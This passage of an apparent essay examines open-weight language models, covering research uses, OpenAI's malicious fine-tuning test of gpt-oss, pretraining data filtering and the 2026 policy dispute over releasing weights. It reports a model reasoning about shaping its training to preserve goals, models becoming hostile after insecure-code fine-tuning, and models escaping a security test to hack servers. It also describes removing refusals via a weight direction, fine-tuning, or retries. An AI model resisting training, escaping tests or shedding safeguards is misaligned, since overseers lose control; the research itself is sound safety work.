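A single direction therefore controlled much of this behaviour in all 13 models, which came from several companies. Nobody could have run the experiment through an interface that returns only text. The experiment also shows how easily someone with the weights can disable a safeguard.

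Open weights also make controlled fine-tuning possible. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an Olmo 2 model on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then added one kind of example at a time and tested each version.

| Fine-tuning examples | MATH (%) | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | HumanEval, programming (%) | IFEval, instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 6.6 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 61.7 |
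| With more mathematics | 14.2 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 54.0 |
| With more code | 6.9 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 57.3 |
| With more exact instructions | 7.9 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 74.1 |

The extra mathematics examples doubled the MATH score but made the model worse at programming and following instructions. Surprisingly, examples of exact instructions raised the school mathematics score even more than the mathematics examples did. All the versions started from the same weights, so the differences come from the examples or from chance. Comparing two companies' finished models could not isolate the effect of the examples in this way.

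### Tracing behaviour to the training text

Researchers cannot tell from a model's weights alone where a behaviour came from. Stella Biderman and colleagues, who introduced Pythia, used its data and checkpoints to test whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it processes late in training. If it were, a developer could protect private or copyrighted passages by placing them at the start of training.

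They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Because they knew the order of the data, they could then count the memorised sequences in successive stretches of training. If position makes no difference, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^−λ ÷ k!

where P(k) is the chance of finding k memorised sequences in a stretch and λ is the average number, the same for early and late stretches. If the model memorised late text more easily, λ would rise over the course of training. The Poisson distribution with a constant λ fitted the counts very well. Moving a sensitive passage to another part of training would therefore not have protected it, at least in models of this size.

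A second experiment tested a suspicion, first raised about GPT-J, that models do best on sums that appear often in their training text. At several checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues counted how often particular numbers and facts had appeared in the text processed so far, and compared the counts with the model's accuracy. After about 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did clearly better on frequent items, but smaller models did not.

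Frequency and accuracy could both depend on something else, so it helps to change the training text and observe the effect. In a third experiment, the team took late checkpoints of several models and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on standard tests than the originals. Researchers who have only a finished model cannot run this experiment because they lack the earlier checkpoint and the training text that followed it.

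Other groups have traced test scores in the same way. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. A developer who removes only exact copies would miss these paraphrases. This matters for the debate about lag, which relies on benchmark scores from models whose data outsiders cannot search.

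Open training data also matters for research on reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards improved a model's test scores as much as correct rewards did, apparently because the test questions were already in its training text. They therefore removed any reinforcement-learning problems that overlapped with the earlier training text before training a version of Olmo 3 by R1-Zero's method. Outsiders cannot do the same for Qwen, the base model in most public attempts to rebuild R1, because Alibaba has not released the model's training data.

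Open data also lets a team change a model's design while keeping the rest the same. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) replaced some of the layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with layers that carry a running summary of the text. The resulting model used the same number of training tokens and the same compute as Olmo 3 7B, and scored slightly higher in mathematics (55.1 against 54.6) and code (32.4 against 30.9).

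Some results depend on chance because every model starts from random weights. To account for this, Stanford researchers trained ten small copies of GPT-2 from different starting weights on OpenWebText, the dataset from the Brown students' copy. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) still uses these models, together with Pythia and Olmo, to study how models acquire language.

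Pythia's age is becoming a problem because newer models have different designs and far more training. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five small base models that could replace it. Wiggers (2026) describes them in *Introducing Olmicro* as fully open, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

### Alignment research on open-weight models

In October 2026, Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, reported that Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Developers rely on training to correct a model's faults, and this fails if the model adapts its behaviour to avoid being changed.

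An outsider would have had great difficulty doing this study on a proprietary model, because the evidence is in the unedited reasoning, which OpenAI has hidden since o1. A summary might omit a rare passage of this kind without the reader knowing. The developer has the full reasoning and the records of the real training run, so it could do the study better than Apollo if it wants to look and is willing to publish what it finds.

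Researchers have studied the same question in both proprietary and open models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The team found a weaker form of the same effect in an open-weight Qwen model. Outsiders could look for the cause only in open models, because they had no access to GPT-4o's activations. OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-4o's internals and published their findings a few months later.

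Apollo could not determine from the open weights where GLM-5.3's habit came from. The model may have learned it from articles about AI safety, which discuss this kind of reasoning. To test that, someone would have to search the training text and train a model without those articles, much as Biderman and colleagues retrained models after changing the pronouns in their data.

### Whether reliable science needs open models

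Michaelov and colleagues argue that most research on how language models behave should use open-weight models, because a company can change, retire or conceal parts of a proprietary one. They want reviewers to reject papers that use a proprietary model without addressing these problems. They consider proprietary models insufficient for interpretability research, and open-weight models can be insufficient too when the question is about the training data. James Landay of Stanford is stricter, and calls weights without data "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). He wants universities to build leading models themselves.

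In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) similarly recommend starting with small, open models, because a finding is of little use if nobody can repeat the measurement. They describe a team that rechecked seven papers reporting that reinforcement learning had improved a model's reasoning. The gains disappeared because the papers had understated the original models' scores.

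But an open model isn't enough to make a study reproducible. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in code, documentation and records of software versions. Some of these papers had badges for sharing their materials, but a badge often meant only that the materials existed. Researchers can fix much of what is missing without help from AI companies.

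The main objection to relying on open models is that findings on weaker models may not hold at the frontier. Michaelov and colleagues reply that claims about the superior performance of proprietary models are unreliable, because outsiders cannot compare the underlying models fairly. That is a good reply to someone choosing a model for its scores, but it does not help most people worried about advanced AI, who want to know whether a finding about Olmo is also true of Claude Fable 5.2.

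Some findings from open models are more likely than others to hold in other models. Arditi and colleagues found the direction that controls refusal in every model they tested, over a wide range of sizes, which is a fair reason to expect it in others. But the link between frequency and accuracy was absent from the smaller Pythia models, so a team that had studied only those would have reached the wrong conclusion about larger ones. The effect of insecure code was much stronger in GPT-4o than in Qwen. A suite of models in many sizes shows whether an effect grows or fades with scale, but the trend may not continue from Pythia's largest model, with 12 billion parameters, to one trained with thousands of times as much compute.

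For safety, the mismatch is most serious in behaviours that only capable models can show. A model that cannot work out that it is in training, for example, cannot change its behaviour in response. Apollo's result is useful partly because GLM-5.3 is strong enough to do this. No fully open model of comparable strength existed when Pythia appeared.

### Access on a company's terms

Companies could instead let selected researchers study their proprietary models. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and British and American government testers had similar access in 2026. This arrangement lets researchers study frontier models without companies releasing the weights to everyone, which neither Olmo nor Kimi can offer.

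Research that depends on a company granting access to its model has two weaknesses. The company chooses the researchers and the questions, and can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. Other scientists cannot repeat the work unless they receive the same access to the same version. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies could let users select an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances that nothing has changed. They know of no company that does all three.

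Developers could also give researchers access to more than a model's text output. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, runs open-weight models on its own computers and lets researchers read their internal activations remotely. A company could offer the same access to a proprietary model without handing over the weights. It might still refuse, because detailed activations could help a competitor copy the model. For research on the most capable systems, such access would be a large improvement on present practice. Researchers would still need models like Pythia, because access to a finished model does not let them train it again on different text.

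### Why so few models are fully open

Money is the most obvious reason. A well-funded institute can afford a final training run for $2.75 million, but repeated experiments and a permanent staff cost far more. The US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded $152 million to a project led by Ai2, and the project's machines began operating in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). That is a very large grant for academic research, but Meta's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about the same amount every 11 hours.

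Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had already paid for their models and could have published the data at little extra expense. Copyright gives them another reason to withhold it. When authors sued Meta in 2023, they could cite its paper on LLaMA, which named the pirated Books3 collection as a source. The paper on Llama 2, published that same month, described the data only as a new mix of publicly available text. Listing sources makes it easier for copyright owners to find out that a developer used their work, so a developer that withholds the list may never be challenged.

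Openly licensed text avoids this problem. EleutherAI and its partners have assembled a corpus of such text, the Common Pile. In 2025 they used it to train 7-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as first- and second-generation Llama models of the same size trained with similar compute. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a model as large as Kimi K3, which would need much more text.

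The remaining reason companies withhold their data is competition. Good copies of GPT-3 differed from poor ones in large part because they were trained on better text, and a rival could use a company's cleaned data in its own next model. Xing observes that open releases disclose the methods for building the data less often than any other part. A company can get outside developers to adopt its model by releasing only the weights, so publishing the data would bring it little further business. Ai2, EleutherAI and the institute in Abu Dhabi can publish everything because grants, donors or a government fund their research, so they do not have to recover the cost from customers.

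## gpt-oss and the safety dispute over releasing weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two reasoning models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, for anyone to download. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which it had released in stages. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models at once, after trying to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the larger one. Eleven months later, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, American officials discussed blocking Chinese open-weight models, and the leading AI companies argued in public about whether such models make people safer.

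### What a developer gives up

A company that sells access to a model runs every copy of it, so it can look for suspicious requests, ban users, repair bypassed safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the weights and run the model unmonitored on private machines. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but someone with the weights can often train the refusals away.

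Government testers have found these refusals to be a small obstacle even without such training. In AISI's 2026 hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to retry a few times. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks in their tests. The harm people can do with an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on its abilities, and a developer estimating that harm has to test the model without its refusals.

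### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would alter the model first. They therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, enough to train gpt-oss further but not to build a similar model from scratch.

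OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further for biology and another for hacking.

Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to search the web and answer specialist questions. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches "High" biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. None of the tests measured such help directly. Most used harmless questions about skills that creating a threat would require. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a proprietary model by evading its safeguards. They also compared it with open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2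 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

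The fine-tuned model still scored below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four other tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web search.

The team trained the model on 264 hacking-competition puzzles, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by no more than chance could explain, and o3 did better. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Many of the failures came from mismanaging time limits, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. By extrapolation, the model would have needed 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of a program, but so many failures on somebody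 else's live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss had not reached High in either, and OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because those models did not get the same fine-tuning. Correcting for this would strengthen the case for release. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the model only basic tools, had few training examples in some areas and did not try further pretraining, so a real attacker might achieve more, which weakens the case. There was also little room for error in biology, because OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released a month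 earlier, as High in that field as a precaution.

### Removing dangerous text before training

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and cut several other biology collections by about half. The cut had no visible effect on biology or general tests, where gpt-oss scored about the same as o4-mini, a proprietary model that OpenAI had trained without the cut.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), a team from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, got a much clearer result with a more thorough filter. They used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology that people could misuse. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A small classifier could then examine the others and readmit the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training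 the model.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as a Pythia model, on 550 billion tokens. The training compute for each was

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

or about 7% of GPT-3's. One model saw the unfiltered text. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

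The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about hazardous biology, they did no better than guessing when judging each answer separately. They did somewhat better when shown all the answers together, but a model can gain points on such a test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but suspect that some clues remained.

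The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted far longer. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the best of the rival safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

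The attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which costs $68 at $2 per processor-hour, and used less than 0.06% as much text as pretraining. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had more than 10,000 times that budget. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering stops casual tampering, but it doesn't show whether it would stop a wealthy and patient attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was put in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is weaker if the model can combine many passages and apply them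 to a new problem.

Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It is less effective against hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill that no developer wants to remove. Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro, for example, lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test by only 9.5 points.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by what attackers already had. Marginal risk is the extra harm that a release makes possible:

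marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term depends heavily on which existing models an attacker could use instead, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 show. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, and reached step 17 of the network attack on average.

| What attackers could use instead | ExploitBench (%) | Network attack (average step) | What K3 adds |
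|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | 24 | 11 | 8 points, 6 steps |
| Best American models, safeguards off | 76 | 28.5 | Nothing |

If the safeguards on American models always worked, attackers would have to use GLM-5.2, and K3 would add eight points and six steps. It would add nothing if the safeguards never worked, because attackers would already have something better. The actual gain is somewhere in between, but the results cannot show where because the testers switched the safeguards off.

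Test scores also omit price, so a release can add to the danger without setting a record. AISI calculated that one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

There is a more basic objection to marginal risk as a rule for deciding what to release. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than eight points above the best open-weight model at the time. Starting from GLM-5.2, six releases could reach

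24 + 6 × 8 = 72%,

which is close to the best American models of July 2026, and no developer would have broken the rule. EleutherAI's 2021 argument for releasing its models had the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues accept the objection. They recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well, because a series of small steps could otherwise carry open-weight models to a dangerous level.

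An absolute limit stays the same when another developer releases a stronger model. But once a published model exceeds the limit, developers who respect it give up the benefits of release and prevent little harm, so the limit works well only if nearly everyone observes it. The steps between models have not all been small, either. Three months later, K3.1 Pro's reported ExploitBench score was more than double K3's.

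### The letter of July 2026

K3 turned the argument into a political dispute. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Commerce Department had already considered such a blacklist in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

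On 24 July, technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including NVIDIA, Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to counter any government move to limit open-weight models in the name of safety.

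The signatories admit that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think a large community of researchers will find and fix more faults than one company, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They oppose "premature restrictions" and ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power.

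A recent incident supported part of their case. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face's servers. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model's safeguards blocked their attempt to investigate. This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, and the attack came from proprietary models. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, because the company selling the commercial model could have given verified defenders a less restricted version.

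OpenAI's position was ambiguous. A few days before the letter, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written in a post that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that OpenAI signed late and, according to the New York Times, was privately lobbying with Anthropic to restrict Chinese models. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models had a role and that it wanted a national framework. A company can consistently oppose general limits on open weights while seeking limits on its Chinese competitors, but these are very different policies.

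Many other signatories had money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them. Because of these interests, the number of signatures is poor evidence about safety.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said it also would not address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret.

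Amodei also proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, suppressing large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei disagreed with the signatories mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare but a defence could take years. Both sides may be right about different fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and accepted by the public. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions, but testing what a model can do doesn't show how quickly society could respond.

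Critics suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic does face price competition from open-weight models, but under the proposal its own models would have to pass the same tests.

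Even so, identical tests would be harder on open developers. A company can repair or withdraw a proprietary model if users find a fault after its release, but an open developer can't fix or recall the copies that others have downloaded. Testers would therefore have to examine the most dangerous version that someone could make from the open weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* makes the related point that a company can certify the safe behaviour of a closed model because it controls every copy, but nobody can do so for all the altered copies of an open one.

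### What Washington decided

The administration adopted neither a ban nor Amodei's tests. On 4 August it told American AI companies that its new testing framework would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that American open-weight models were exempt too. Companies were to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and participation was officially voluntary. Xinhua adds that the government might still examine open-weight models if their abilities increased sharply.

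This is hard to defend on principle as a safety policy, because it tests the models that a company can still withdraw and exempts those that nobody can. It was easier to defend in practice last August, when K3 was far behind the American models at hacking, but K3.1 Pro has since weakened that defence. The government can also test some foreign models without a legal requirement. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results for K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, because Moonshot had already offered the model as a service. But they had little time and no power to delay the release.

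By mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes narrower measures, including limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models. The Commerce Department also tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai allegedly postponed releases as a result. Hardware limits can slow the development of new Chinese models but don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

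### Agreed limits and public weights

In September Amodei published an essay proposing to slow frontier development, with outside evaluators inside the laboratories and checks when a model reaches certain levels of ability. Xataka observed that he never mentions open weights in it. They matter because a limit can either prevent anyone from building a model above a certain level or keep models at that level in a few hands while everyone else prepares.

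Public weights make the first purpose harder to achieve because they give outsiders the result of pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. The reinforcement learning that follows can be cheap, as it was for R1, and Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro with further reinforcement learning. If the weights of a model just below the limit were public, many more groups could afford to train it past the limit, and an agreement among a few laboratories would not bind those groups.

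In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, by contrast, researchers used the company's best methods and assumed a large budget, but hardly improved the model's hacking ability. They think this was because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and carry out tasks. Outsiders may therefore be able to add little to a model that its developer has trained thoroughly, and much more to one released before such training.

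The second purpose is even harder to achieve. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If the leading laboratories stop at some level of capability and their competitors do not, an open developer will eventually reach that level and can publish the weights, giving everyone the ability that the laboratories had agreed to handle carefully. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, out of self-interest.

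He also argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. By Raschka's count, that lead was 93 days on 3 December, at least for open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic, estimating that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. They learn from American models through distillation and adopt methods that American research has already tested. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China too. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from.

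This is a good argument that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. It is less reassuring about public weights, because a competitor that advances more slowly can still catch up with a leader that has stopped. Qian raises a different problem. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If companies agree to slow down only once their lead is large enough, but never define "large enough", they may never slow down.

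In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thought this would slow development more than Amodei's plan. It might, because rival hosts could sell each new model on the day of its release, leaving developers less revenue to spend on the next one. But the law would not cover models that companies use only internally, so a laboratory could keep its best model for its own research. Attackers would also get every released model, and nobody could take it back.
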